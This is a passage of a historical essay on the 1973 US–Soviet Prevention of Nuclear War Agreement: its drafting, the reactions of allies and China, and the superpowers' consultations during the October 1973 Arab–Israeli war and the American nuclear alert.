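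This complaint was reasonable, since a ban with an exception for threats to the global balance would not have applied in any case that mattered. But the United States had no treaty with China either, and a Soviet conquest of China would have upset the balance far more than troops in India. By refusing both exceptions, Moscow was asking Washington to give up any nuclear threat on China's behalf, without either side having to name China.

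The Soviet leaders in turn asked how matters would stand between Moscow and Washington if an American ally attacked a Soviet ally and Moscow struck back at the attacker. They did not answer the question, and concluded that the will to prevent nuclear war was a better guide for the treaty than trying to foresee every situation. People often defend declaratory accords this way, and the argument has some force, but it also meant the Soviet leaders did not have to settle the hardest case they could think of.

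While Kissinger was in Moscow from 9 to 15 September, Soviet representatives gave American officials a note, which the Office of the Historian reproduces as *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union*. It announced that Moscow would ask the UN General Assembly to renounce force and prohibit the use of nuclear weapons "for all time", adding a public proposal to the private one. Kissinger raised the note with Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations, on 19 September. Two days later, Dobrynin handed over a revised draft of the bilateral treaty that still had the ban in its first article.

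### Gromyko rejects the American reply

Kissinger finally produced an American counter-draft over lunch at the Soviet embassy on 2 October 1972. It was titled "Declaration", whereas Moscow wanted a treaty. Instead of a ban, the two countries would declare that their goal was to remove the danger of nuclear war and that they intended to "work toward the establishment of binding obligations" that would rule out the use of nuclear weapons.

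Gromyko disliked it immediately. According to the Office of the Historian's record, he objected that it was "only 'intend'". Kissinger offered to change the word to "will" and marked his own copy. Gromyko told Dobrynin in Russian that it was completely wrong and that this was sad. He then complained to Kissinger that the text was weaker than the Basic Principles, and that refusing the obligation amounted to justifying the use of nuclear weapons. Dobrynin asked whether the Americans intended to use them. Kissinger answered "Obviously not", but explained that the allies depended more on nuclear weapons for their defence. Dobrynin pointed out that the Soviet draft already exempted existing alliances.

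On the text alone, Dobrynin was right. Article III of the Soviet draft protected obligations to other states and the right of self-defence, in language close to what the Americans themselves wanted. But Washington worried about how others would read the whole document. A German or Chinese reader would see a ban in the first article and an exemption in the third, and might reasonably wonder which one an American president would act on in a crisis.

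Kissinger then seemed to give ground. He suggested that the Americans had perhaps been wrong to keep modifying Article I, and should see whether they could "essentially accept" it and put the qualifications elsewhere. Gromyko agreed warmly. But Kissinger was probably playing for time, since he had assured Brimelow in August that the White House would never accept anything that weakened the deterrent. Kissinger asked Gromyko not to treat the American draft as a formal reply and promised a definite answer in November, after the presidential election.

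Kissinger had not been entirely frank with the British either. He told Brimelow that he had not agreed to let Nixon and Brezhnev discuss the proposal at the Moscow summit, but at the October lunch Gromyko referred to a "preliminary exchange" about it between the two leaders in Moscow. In June 1973 Kissinger told reporters that, at the end of that summit, Brezhnev had put the subject on the agenda for the following year.

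### How the ban became an objective

By the spring of 1973 the two sides were working from a longer text to which Brimelow had contributed a good deal. According to the newspaper report, Kissinger told the British in March that Brimelow's version was vaguer and seemed to convey more, "but in fact meant a great deal less", and that the Americans probably could not have done it as well. Nixon knew about the arrangement. The Nixon Foundation's log of his 5 March conversation with Kissinger lists Brimelow and Trend, along with China's likely response.

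The newspaper gave Brimelow too much credit for one sentence in Article I, though. It presented the sentence as his work, but the wording largely repeats the second of the Basic Principles, which Brezhnev had already signed. If Brimelow put it there, copying that text was a clever way to replace the ban, because Gromyko could hardly object to it.

The phrase in that sentence about excluding nuclear war has a different origin. Kissinger told the British in April that Dobrynin had asked for it and that the Americans were reluctant. Dobrynin then suggested excluding nuclear war between the two countries only, and Kissinger objected. Like the original ban, a promise limited to the two superpowers would have left Moscow free to attack China. Dobrynin finally agreed to cover war with other countries as well, and the phrase became the only new commitment in the article.

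The most important American change was in Article II. In October the Americans had written that the nuclear goal "presupposes" an end to the threat or use of force in international relations generally. This made nuclear restraint conditional, so if the Soviet army invaded another country, the promise about nuclear weapons would lose its basis. By April they had softened "presupposes" to "proceed from the premise", but Kissinger was still trying to make the first article depend on the second, and the Soviets were resisting. The connection is looser in the signed text, where refraining from force is simply a means to the objective in Article I.

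| | Soviet draft, September 1972 | American draft, October 1972 | Signed text, June 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty | Declaration | Agreement |
| Nuclear weapons | The two countries undertake not to use them against each other | They will work toward binding obligations to preclude their use | Removing the danger of nuclear war and nuclear use is an objective of policy |
| Force in general | Nothing in the main articles | The nuclear goal presupposes an end to force | Each party proceeds from the premise that both will refrain where peace is in danger |
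| Wars between other countries | Both make all efforts to prevent a nuclear war | Both make every effort to prevent a nuclear war | Both consult urgently and make every effort to avert the risk |
| Alliances and self-defence | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The consultation clause developed from the fourth row of the table. Both governments had wanted from the start to keep other countries' wars from dragging them into a nuclear one, and a Soviet article was the first to cover this. Neither the main articles of the September draft nor the American reply contained a duty to consult. By April 1973 the fourth article had evidently become uncontroversial, because Kissinger said only briefly that it came from the Basic Principles. Nobody at that month's meeting discussed what would count as a risk or who would decide that one had arisen.

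The Americans and British spent much longer on a fifth article, which they dropped. The British had suggested it, and it provided for a joint Soviet–American group to study and consult on such problems. Kissinger feared that it would look like a condominium, joint rule by the two superpowers over everyone else. "What else would a condominium do?" he asked. Sonnenfeldt thought it suggested permanent machinery. Kissinger also feared that Moscow could use the group to force talks on subjects Washington preferred to delay. Brimelow gave the article up easily and admitted that the British had not really believed in it. They had proposed it to keep the Soviets occupied without reaching a conclusion, and had expected Moscow to object.

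Moscow did object, so nobody defended the article and it was left out of the signed agreement. It would have created the only body that might have worked out in advance how consultations would run or what either side would regard as a nuclear risk. The body might have achieved very little, given why the British proposed it. But the Americans disliked it partly because it would have given the agreement some practical effect, which is part of why the two governments had a duty to consult in October 1973 but no procedure for doing so.

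### Zavidovo

Kissinger travelled to the Soviet Union on 4 May 1973 to prepare for Brezhnev's visit to Washington, and the two met at Zavidovo, the Soviet leadership's hunting preserve outside Moscow. The State Department's historians note that the first session, on 5 May, lasted almost two and a half hours and dealt mainly with the nuclear agreement. Arms limits came up only in connection with it. Kissinger had told the British in April that the agreement was almost the only thing the Soviets were still pressing, and that Dobrynin had begun calling it a central theme of Soviet domestic policy. When Trend asked why it mattered so much to the Soviets, Kissinger moved on to when to tell NATO.

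At Zavidovo, Brezhnev also handed over a draft set of principles for the next round of arms talks. Kissinger reported to Washington that principles alone would not take the negotiations very far, because they were bound to contain "much compromise language which would later be subject to dispute". This is also a strong objection to declaratory accords, including the one Kissinger was then finishing.

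### Allies, China and the fear of condominium

In April Kissinger and the British had planned to tell the NATO Council about the agreement shortly before Brezhnev arrived. Kissinger first had to inform the State Department, where only the deputy secretary, Kenneth Rush, knew about it. When Kissinger asked what they should say about having talked to the British, Trend told him to say nothing.

The allies reacted badly to the agreement, as Robert Kleiman, a *New York Times* journalist on leave in Europe, reported that September. A West German minister told him that the only allied leaders who had learned of it before the signing were Heath, Chancellor Willy Brandt of West Germany and President Georges Pompidou of France. All three had promised secrecy. Brandt took this literally and told none of his ministers, so he commented on the text without advice from anyone who understood the defence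 questions. His cabinet was still protesting three months later, mostly against Nixon and Kissinger.

The West Germans wanted to know whether an American president would now have to consult Moscow before defending them. Kissinger repeated on 25 June that alliance obligations were unaffected, and added that the consultation clause gave no guidance on what to do once war had begun. Foreign Minister Walter Scheel flew to Washington on 11 July, reportedly still worried. Defence Minister Georg Leber raised the issue again within a week and came home with an assurance that the agreement would become invalid the moment the East attacked a NATO member, although the text contains no such provision.

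Leber's assurance did not settle the matter, because the doubt was less about law than about how an American president would behave. The Bonn newspaper *General-Anzeiger* suspected that after a conventional attack Washington would try talking to Moscow before risking a nuclear war. West Germany, on the front line, needed Soviet leaders to believe that Washington would not wait to talk, and the consultation clause gave a hesitant president a respectable reason to do so. Kissinger had added to the doubt by naming the Berlin crises among those the agreement might have prevented. Kleiman pointed out that if the superpowers managed the next Berlin crisis by themselves, they would make a farce of the alliance.

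French officials opposed the agreement for a more specific reason. Between 1958 and 1962, President Charles de Gaulle had repeatedly asked the United States to promise to consult Britain and France about nuclear threats anywhere in the world, and it had refused. Now it had made that promise to the Soviet Union, the alliance's main adversary.

American officials tried to play down the 1973 agreement. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said that it did "not mean a hell of a lot". Soviet commentators undid much of this effort by ranking it first among the agreements of the two summits, and Brezhnev spoke of the two countries' "special responsibility" for preventing war. If the agreement meant as little as the Americans suggested, it was hard to see why they had risked upsetting their allies for it.

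Kissinger had foreseen trouble with China as well. In April Trend remarked that Article I protected the Chinese, since it covered nuclear war with other countries. "I don't know if they want to be protected", Kissinger replied. He imagined them asking what "these bastards" in Moscow and Washington were really up to. He defended the agreement to Beijing by arguing that a Soviet attack on China would break the Soviet promise to the United States in Article II, which would give Washington a legal basis for taking China's side. He made a version of this argument in public on 25 June, saying he could hardly conceive of an attack on China that would not endanger international peace.

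Kleiman lists China, Western Europe and Japan among those hostile to the agreement, and he was sceptical of Kissinger's argument. He thought a signature would not stop a Soviet government frightened enough to attack China's nuclear installations. It might even inform Washington shortly beforehand and claim to have complied with the consultation clause. Kissinger denied that the agreement allowed this, but the objection is still a good one because the clause requires talks and forbids nothing if they fail.

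The suspicion of condominium damaged trust in Washington more than anything measurable, and it did so while Kissinger was trying to reassure the Europeans. On 23 April, four days after he went through the draft with the British, he gave a speech calling for a new statement of principles between the United States and Europe, to answer European fears that Washington was losing interest in them. He was asking the allies to negotiate a common position with him while hiding from most of them a negotiation with Moscow about their own defence.

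### Was it worth the effort?

Kissinger was already drafting replies with Brimelow in August 1972, when Nixon was heading for an easy re-election, so the Watergate scandal cannot explain the decision to negotiate. Some European officials thought Nixon had agreed because the scandal left him desperate for a successful summit, and that may explain some of the hurry in 1973.

Kissinger gave Brimelow a better explanation at the time. He said the administration did not want to be classed as either hawks or doves. It could act firmly when it had to only if the public saw that it was ready to work for détente, so it did not want to rebuff Brezhnev. He returned to this in April 1973, when he told the British that he hated to think where the administration would be at home if it had bad relations with Moscow and Beijing on top of the war in Vietnam. The agreement was partly meant to give the administration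 more freedom to act at home, and a text that meant very little suited this purpose well. Kissinger also hoped to use Article II on China's behalf.

On these terms Kissinger did fairly well. He turned the proposed ban into an objective, preserved the American right to use nuclear weapons first, and gave Brezhnev something to sign in Washington. But in his memoirs he described the result as at best marginally useful and wrote that the agreement had "achieved little that was positive".

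His verdict seems about right if the comparison is with the Soviet draft, since the signed text was far safer for NATO. It is harder to show that the text was better than a polite refusal in May 1972 would have been. Washington had flatly rejected the Soviet proposal of July 1970, yet the arms talks where Moscow made it still produced a treaty two years later. Brezhnev had also tolerated the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, so he would probably have accepted a refusal too.

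The Soviet Union renewed its request after the agreement. On 24 November 1974 Brezhnev proposed to Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, a treaty in which the two countries would agree not to use nuclear weapons against each other or anyone else. According to the summary of the Office of the Historian's record, Ford was interested, asked whether it would cover tactical or strategic attacks, and agreed to continue the discussion.

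## What did the two governments do during the October 1973 war?

On the night of 23 June 1973, a day after signing the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement, Brezhnev kept Nixon and Kissinger up late at Nixon's house in San Clemente, California, to warn them about the Middle East. Israel had held Egypt's Sinai Peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights since capturing them in 1967, and Brezhnev feared a war unless the superpowers pushed for negotiations. In *The October War and U.S. Policy*, a guide to the declassified American documents, Burr (2003) recounts that Brezhnev wanted agreement on principles such as guarantees of Israeli withdrawal. Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that evening. Kissinger noted privately that it was "typical of Soviets" to spring the subject on them at the last moment.

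Brezhnev had given other warnings. In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, a report to Moscow, Dobrynin (1973) describes reminding Kissinger on 9 October that Brezhnev had repeatedly warned him and Nixon and had received only evasive answers.

Two pledges applied at this stage: the third of the Basic Principles, on preventing conflicts that increase international tension, and Article I of the 1973 agreement, on preventing situations that could dangerously worsen relations. Brezhnev at least acted on them by raising the subject, while Nixon did less. On 28 June Secretary of State William Rogers suggested secret talks between Egypt and Israel, but Nixon stopped him, ostensibly because the White House was waiting to hear from Brezhnev. On 10 September Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, that he felt "no immediate pressure" to start negotiations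 and wanted to split and exhaust the Arabs.

It was easy for Nixon to mistake Brezhnev's warning for bargaining, because it came with a demand, the principles Brezhnev proposed were close to Egypt's terms, and Moscow was still arming Egypt and Syria. According to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US President R. Nixon* (1973), Nixon said on 30 October that Brezhnev had been right at San Clemente and that he himself had long underestimated the danger, and he asked Dobrynin to tell Brezhnev so.

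### What Moscow knew before the attack

In October 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to go to war without telling Moscow. He informed the Soviet ambassador in Cairo on 3 October 1973 that war was imminent, but Moscow learned the hour only on the morning of the attack. Some of this comes from a Soviet journalist in Cairo whom American diplomats suspected of working for the KGB, and Burr could not confirm all of the journalist's details. But the account is consistent with Soviet behaviour. On 4 October the Israelis noticed that Moscow was evacuating its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria.

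Brezhnev did not pass the news on to Nixon, and neither agreement required him to. Telling Washington would in practice have meant telling Israel, which would have betrayed a client's plans.

American officials noticed the evacuation. On the morning of 6 October, William Quandt of the National Security Council staff considered two explanations: Moscow "had gotten wind" of a coming war, or the Arabs and the Soviets had quarrelled. American intelligence thought a quarrel more likely, because it assumed that the Arabs would not attack while Israel was stronger. A private message from Brezhnev could therefore have been very useful, even though the Americans already had the main evidence.

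Kissinger, who had become secretary of state two weeks earlier while keeping his White House post, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. An assistant secretary of state woke him at 6.15 a.m. with news of the coming attack, according to the OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, part of an official Pentagon history. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin, asked Moscow to restrain Egypt and Syria, and told the Israelis not to strike first. Egypt and Syria attacked within two hours.

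Later that day Kissinger complained to Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's report of 6 October, Kissinger cited the evacuation as evidence that Moscow had known in advance, and said there had been "convenient occasions in recent days" to tell Nixon in confidence. Dobrynin denied this and said Moscow had neither directed nor encouraged the attack. That second claim seems to have been true, but Kissinger's complaint was that Moscow had known about the attack and not told Nixon.

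### Talking about a ceasefire and arming the combatants

Soviet leaders considered the war a "gross miscalculation" because they expected the Arabs to lose, and they pressed Egypt and Syria to stop. They also encouraged other Arab governments to help. Around 8 October, the Soviet ambassador in Algiers gave President Houari Boumedienne a message from Brezhnev urging support for the Arab side. In the version in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* (1973), Brezhnev blames the fighting entirely on Israel's leaders and accuses "imperialist circles" of protecting them.

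On 9 October Kissinger protested to Dobrynin that a Soviet diplomat in Jordan had urged King Hussein to join the war. Dobrynin said he knew nothing about the conversation and that Egypt and Syria were fighting a just war. Kissinger called back that evening and made the better argument that if both superpowers encouraged their "clients" to keep fighting, events could become uncontrollable and lead them into confrontation. Dobrynin refused to put the Arabs and Israel on the same footing. The pledge of restraint made no such distinction, but a government that believes its client is the victim will not see helping it as a lack of restraint.

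American aims were as ambitious as Soviet ones. On the evening of 6 October, Kissinger told China's representative in Washington, Huang Zhen, that he wanted to prevent the Soviets from gaining a dominant position in the Middle East and to show the Arabs that "whoever gets help from the Soviet Union cannot achieve his objective". The same day, White House staff were asking how to use the crisis to reduce Soviet influence. Any meaningful reading of "unilateral advantage", the term used in the 1972 Basic Principles, would cover gains of this kind.

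On 10 October, the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, judged that the Arabs would gain no more ground. Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow would accept a Security Council resolution for a ceasefire in place if a third country proposed it and Moscow did not have to vote for it. Kissinger stalled to give Israel time to advance, but blamed the delay on Vice-President Spiro Agnew's resignation. He warned Dinitz that he could not delay for ever. By the time Israel was willing to accept a ceasefire, its forces had begun to gain ground, and Sadat refused.

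An Egyptian official later told Kissinger that Moscow had discouraged Cairo from accepting a ceasefire at this point by promising more weapons. Kissinger told Dobrynin the story and said he did not particularly believe it. Burr gives good reason to doubt it, since Soviet leaders regarded Sadat's refusal as a serious blunder.

Both superpowers were meanwhile flying in arms. The Soviet airlift started first, and American, Greek and Israeli intelligence had detected it by 10 October. Moscow had decided on it early in the war, partly to gain prestige in the Arab world. At first the Americans only let Israeli airliners, with their markings painted out, collect missiles and bombs in the United States. On 9 October Nixon approved everything on Israel's list of consumable supplies except laser bombs, and promised to replace aircraft and tanks if the need became acute. Private American airlines did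 not want to be involved in the war, so on 13 October Nixon ordered a large military airlift. Two days later a State Department official reported seventeen flights a day, with 25,000 tons of supplies approved. The French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained that Brezhnev and Kissinger were shaking hands while "sending thousands of tons of arms by air".

The two governments discussed these supplies, but Kissinger misled Dobrynin about them. On 10 October, Kissinger reproached Dobrynin over the Soviet shipments. Two days later, Dobrynin confronted Kissinger with reports of American weapons reaching Israel and reminded him that he had said the White House was refusing urgent new requests. Kissinger replied that the Soviet information was largely untrue. Some of it may have been untrue, such as a report of 150 American military pilots travelling to Israel as tourists, but Nixon had approved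 Israel's list three days earlier.

Kissinger and Dobrynin had a more useful exchange over lunch the same day. Kissinger raised American intelligence that Moscow had put three airborne divisions on alert. He warned that if Soviet troops went to the Middle East, the United States would have to respond in kind, which could bring the superpowers close to confrontation. Dobrynin knew nothing about the divisions but complained about American warships and marines moving towards the war. He also delivered a protest about Israeli bombing that had killed Soviet citizens and a torpedo attack that had sunk a Soviet merchant ship in a Syrian port.

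That evening Kissinger officially assured Dobrynin, in Nixon's name, that the United States would not send troops unless the Soviet Union did. He also described the only detailed American plan for intervening, which applied if Arab armies threatened Israel's existence. Dobrynin's report mentions neither accord. But the exchange came close to what a drafter of the consultation clause might have hoped for, because each government learned what worried the other, and Moscow learned what would make Washington act.

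The next day Kissinger did use the language of the Basic Principles. Dobrynin had just read him a message from Brezhnev that tied any ceasefire to an Israeli withdrawal from all the land taken in 1967. According to Dobrynin's report, Kissinger expressed regret that Nixon's search for a solution without "unilateral advantages" for either country had failed. He called the situation the most serious crisis in relations at the highest level, and announced that the United States would supply Israel. Schachter thought a non-binding pledge makes this kind of complaint possible. The complaint did not change Soviet policy, and Kissinger was not being frank about his own. He told his staff on 23 October that the airlift was meant to prolong the fighting until the Arabs "would have to ask for a cease-fire rather than we".

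### The Moscow talks and the broken ceasefire

Israeli forces crossed the Suez Canal in mid-October, and by 18 October Sadat wanted the war to stop. The next day Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that "our two powers" had a responsibility to keep events within limits, and asked him to send Kissinger to Moscow. Dobrynin had expected the invitation to do Moscow some good even if the White House did not send Kissinger.

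Kissinger left within hours, but he was in no hurry to reach a ceasefire. He told the defence and intelligence chiefs that his journey would delay one by a few days. Nixon then undermined this plan by writing to Brezhnev that Kissinger had full authority to negotiate, which made it harder for Kissinger to stall by asking for instructions. *Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (Dobrynin, 1973) quotes Brezhnev's reply, in which he thanked Nixon and said this was exactly how he had understood Kissinger's role.

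On 20 October Nixon went further and instructed Kissinger to agree with Brezhnev on the outline of a permanent settlement, which the two superpowers would then impose on their clients. This proposal applied the "special responsibility" in the third principle more literally than any other made during the war, but it would have been hard to reconcile with the eleventh principle, in which both governments disclaimed special rights. Kissinger was shocked and ignored the instruction because he wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of the peace process.

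Brezhnev and Kissinger agreed on a ceasefire text in a single meeting on 21 October, and the Security Council adopted it as Resolution 338. It called for the fighting to stop within twelve hours, with the armies staying where they were, and for negotiations to follow "under appropriate auspices". Brezhnev took this phrase to mean that both superpowers would take an active part, but Kissinger accepted a role for them only at the start and at critical points. The meeting succeeded as consultation because two people with authority to decide produced a specific text face to face within hours, under pressure from a client state that was losing.

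But Kissinger also let Israel know that it need not stop on time. In a cable from Moscow he told Dinitz that Washington "would understand" if Israel needed "some additional time for military dispositions". This was partly excusable, because a communications failure had delayed his messages to the Israelis by several hours. His remark to Prime Minister Golda Meir in Tel Aviv on 22 October is harder to excuse. He told her there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if her forces moved during the night, while he was flying home. That afternoon the Israeli army's chief of staff told him that destroying Egypt's Third Army would take two or three more days, and Kissinger did not caution him against trying. He later wrote that he had "a sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened the Israelis.

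The ceasefire took effect that evening and collapsed within hours. It is unclear who broke it first, but during the night Israel sent large forces across the canal to encircle the Third Army. Meir told the American ambassador that she had ordered her troops to continue fighting until the Egyptians stopped. On 24 October the State Department's intelligence chief, Ray Cline, told Kissinger that Israel was violating the ceasefire to isolate the Third Army and had "no real interest" in stopping.

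Brezhnev sent a protest to Kissinger through the Soviet embassy on the morning of 23 October. That afternoon he sent Nixon two messages over the hotline, the direct link between the two capitals. He wrote that the reason for Israel's "treachery" was "more obvious to you". According to people who worked in the Kremlin, he had begun to suspect that Kissinger had made a deal in Tel Aviv, and he was partly right. Nixon replied that the Egyptians might be at fault, but said he had insisted that Israel stop.

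The United States and the Soviet Union then sponsored Resolution 339, which called for both armies to return to the lines they had held when the ceasefire began. Kissinger told his staff that the problem was a "little flap". On 24 October he told Dinitz that he had instructed the American ambassador at the United Nations to "delay and confuse" the question of the lines. By then the two governments had been consulting for more than two weeks, and Brezhnev had good reason to doubt what the Americans told him.

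### The night of 24–25 October

Sadat now asked both superpowers to send troops or observers to enforce the ceasefire. Early in the evening of 24 October, Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow would support a Security Council resolution calling for this. Kissinger urged against it and warned that if the Soviets wanted a confrontation, "we will have to have one. It would be a pity."

Shortly before 10 p.m. Dobrynin telephoned again and dictated a letter from Brezhnev. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) accused Israel of continuing to seize territory and proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union urgently send troops to Egypt together. If Nixon could not agree, the Soviet Union would face "the necessity urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Brezhnev asked for an immediate and clear reply.

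Brezhnev threatened only to consider acting alone, and much of the letter is an appeal for cooperation. He reminded Nixon of their understanding that they would act jointly, and suggested that doing so in this case would set a good example. He named neither accord, but he presented joint intervention as a natural result of détente.

Brezhnev's intentions matter for judging the American response. Burr relies on Victor Israelyan, a Soviet Middle East expert who later described how the Kremlin handled the crisis. According to Israelyan, Brezhnev personally added the sentence about unilateral steps to press the Americans, and nobody in the Politburo planned to send troops or expected the Americans to react militarily. Sadat's pleas had alarmed the Soviet leaders, and because communications were slow, they believed Israel was still attacking in force when Washington thought the front was quiet.

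Israelyan had some reason to make his former colleagues look harmless, but his account fits what Moscow did next, which was to send only observers. Kissinger had told the Soviet leaders plainly on 12 October that sending Soviet troops would bring an American response, and Israelyan's account suggests that they did not take this warning very seriously.

On 30 October, Kissinger offered Dobrynin another explanation for the letter. He had learned from an Egyptian official that Cairo knew of practically all of Brezhnev's messages to Nixon on the Middle East, and he said he blamed himself for not realising that the harsh tone was probably meant more for Sadat. Kissinger may have been smoothing things over after a quarrel, but the explanation is plausible, since Brezhnev needed to show a desperate client that he was doing something.

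That night, Kissinger and Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, thought the Soviets were trying to exploit Nixon's weakness. The House Judiciary Committee had begun impeachment proceedings over Watergate that day. At 10.20 p.m. Kissinger told Haig, "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President". The Washington Special Action Group, a crisis committee, then met without Nixon until the early morning.

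Nixon's part in the decision is disputed. In his memoirs, he wrote that he told Haig to hold the meeting and that he wanted action, "even the shock of a military alert", but he did not claim to have attended. The Richard Nixon Foundation (2014) repeats his account and credits him with ordering the alert. Burr finds that Nixon did not see the letter until the next day and took no part in the discussion. The National Security Archive says that Kissinger and the secretary of defence, James Schlesinger, gave the order. Burr's version is more convincing, because Nixon had good reason to claim the decision later and what Kissinger told Haig does not suggest that the president was in charge.

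At 11.41 p.m. Admiral Moorer ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, which put nuclear-armed units on their highest peacetime alert. The group had noticed that the Soviet airlift to Egypt had paused, and wrongly concluded that Moscow might be preparing its aircraft to carry troops. It then learned that some East German units were on alert and that transport planes were being prepared to fly to Egypt from Budapest. It put the 82nd Airborne Division on alert and moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean. A message sent to Sadat at 11.55 p.m. was intended to make him withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops.

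The usual explanation for the alert is Brezhnev's letter. The news agency JTA, drawing on declassified CIA briefings, later attributed the alert instead to intelligence that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. This intelligence may well have added to the alarm, but the letter still seems the better explanation, because Haig and Kissinger talked that night about Soviet troops, and Kissinger's explanation to Huang Zhen the next afternoon centred on Brezhnev's threat.

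Kissinger told Huang that the threat was a bluff. Years later he said he had not seen it as one, but that it made no difference because the risk was too great. Quandt, who had thought it a bluff, said that "we wanted to teach him a lesson". The group could have both feared a Soviet landing and welcomed a chance to show firmness. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, concludes from newer documents that the episode was "simply a case of bad crisis management", a description that fits both governments fairly well.

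### The American reply and the clause nobody used

The Americans delivered their answer to the Soviet embassy at 5.40 a.m. on 25 October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. It was sent in Nixon's name, but he had not seen the text. In it, the Americans rejected a joint force, denied that there were any significant violations of the ceasefire, and warned that unilateral action would have "incalculable consequences". They said such action would also violate the Basic Principles and Article II of the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement. They offered instead to add some American and Soviet non-combat personnel to the United Nations observers for a limited time.

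This was the clearest use of the accords in the war, and Article II was a sensible choice because it dealt with the use of force where peace was in danger. But Soviet troops arriving at Egypt's request would not be using force against Egypt, so the argument depended on the likelihood that they would fight Israel. The Americans also left out the sentence on unilateral advantage, although Kissinger had used the phrase twelve days earlier. Burr remarks that neither government was following that principle.

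The American officials did not rely on the consultation clause either, and doing so would have been awkward. The clause required urgent consultations as soon as relations appeared to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. The officials almost certainly saw such a risk when they put nuclear forces on alert at 11.41 p.m., yet their written reply to Brezhnev came six hours later. They could have argued that the clause did not forbid military precautions and that Kissinger had been talking to Dobrynin all evening. But they had used the alert to signal to Moscow before they sent the written reply.

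Dobrynin heard about the American alert on the radio. His *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973) describes broadcasts about American strategic forces coming to readiness, at first with no explanation. Kissinger had expected to keep the alert secret from the public. The NATO allies had no notice until more than seven hours after it began, and several objected at a tense meeting on 26 October. Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger angrily and asked why Washington was trying to create the impression of a dangerous crisis. Kissinger played down the alert, blamed domestic considerations and promised to cancel it the next day.

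Dobrynin then advised Moscow to ask Nixon, under Article IV, to explain the alert, and to announce the request publicly, perhaps in the Security Council. The Soviet leaders did not take up the suggestion. Dobrynin was thinking mainly of propaganda: he wanted to counter the American story that Nixon's firmness had stopped a Soviet invasion, and to avoid the impression that Moscow had given in. Even so, the request would have been a proper use of the clause, because a nuclear alert is the kind of action that a government should have to explain to the other side. Washington would also have found the request hard to refuse.

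Brezhnev's reply, which Dobrynin passed to Kissinger that afternoon, contained no such request and did not mention the alert. Brezhnev disputed the American claim that Israel had stopped fighting, and reported that he had sent seventy people to Cairo to observe the ceasefire. He understood that Nixon was now ready to send observers too, and agreed to act together on that. Dobrynin noted that Kissinger was obviously satisfied with the letter and admitted he had hoped for such a response but had not been sure of it.

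The Soviet leaders kept the crisis from growing by ignoring the alert, which was perhaps the best example of restraint in the whole episode. But they also gave up the chance to establish that an alert requires an explanation. Brezhnev did raise the alert with Nixon on 26 October, writing that it had surprised him and that he saw it as a means of pressure that would not intimidate the Soviet Union.

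On the afternoon of 25 October the Security Council adopted Resolution 340, which demanded an immediate and complete ceasefire and set up a United Nations force to secure it. The force provided outside supervision without putting an American or Soviet army in Egypt. Dobrynin had predicted that Washington, Israel and probably Sadat would try to limit such a force to troops from neutral or developing countries. Sadat eventually rejected American and Soviet observers too, so the joint plan that Brezhnev had accepted was never carried out.

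### How the two governments consulted

Most of the consultation went through Kissinger and Dobrynin. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on these years calls their back channel the principal line of communication between the superpowers. It was fast, and the two men knew each other well. They spoke on the first morning of the war and on most of its important days. But the channel depended heavily on one American, who was also directing the war diplomacy that Brezhnev was complaining about. When Kissinger misled Dobrynin about arms, or encouraged Israel to take more time, Moscow had no other American official it regularly turned to for a better answer.

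The hotline would at least have put Brezhnev's words directly in front of the White House. He used it on 23 and 26 October, but neither government used it for the letters of 24–25 October. Dobrynin dictated Brezhnev's letter over the telephone, and the Americans delivered theirs to the Soviet embassy by hand.

The last hotline exchange produced some results. Israel was still besieging the Third Army, and Sadat had asked Nixon for help. On the night of 26 October, Brezhnev asked Nixon over the hotline to make Israel let food, blood and medical supplies through. He warned that failure to do so would raise serious doubts about American intentions, but did not threaten to act. Kissinger was already pressing Israel on the same point. He sent Dinitz a copy of Brezhnev's message, told him "You will not be permitted to destroy the army", and said that Washington would take the matter to the Security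 Council unless Israel decided by eight the next morning to let the supplies pass.

Meir still refused to make an offer, but Sadat agreed to direct talks between Egyptian and Israeli officers if a supply convoy could reach his troops. Israel accepted early on 27 October. Here an American official restrained a client to avoid a clash with the Soviet Union, which is close to what the two governments had promised in the second and third principles. It is less clear that he acted because of those promises. He also wanted to preserve the American position with Sadat, and he thought it "inconceivable" that Moscow would let Israel destroy the army.

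The two governments began repairing relations immediately. On 26 October Nixon compared the episode to the Cuban missile crisis at a press conference, and the next day Kissinger told Dobrynin that the comparison was unfortunate and that Nixon regretted it. At Camp David on 30 October Dobrynin read Nixon a message in which Brezhnev described a "crisis of confidence" among the Soviet leaders. Nixon defended the alert, in Dobrynin's opinion without much conviction. As Dobrynin was leaving, Nixon said that perhaps the Americans had got "a little carried away", and promised never to allow a real confrontation while he was in office. Dobrynin may have made Nixon sound a little more apologetic than he was, since his superiors would have welcomed an American apology. In his report of 27 October, Dobrynin had blamed the interruption of joint efforts on "the unilateral actions of the White House".

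## Did the Soviet Union exploit the accords in that war?

On 25 October 1973, hours after the nuclear alert, Kissinger told reporters that the United States would "resist any attempt to exploit the policy of detente". JTA's *Kissinger*, a news agency report of the press conference, adds that he did not consider the United States and the Soviet Union to be in confrontation. Many Americans thought Moscow had been exploiting détente since the first day of the war.

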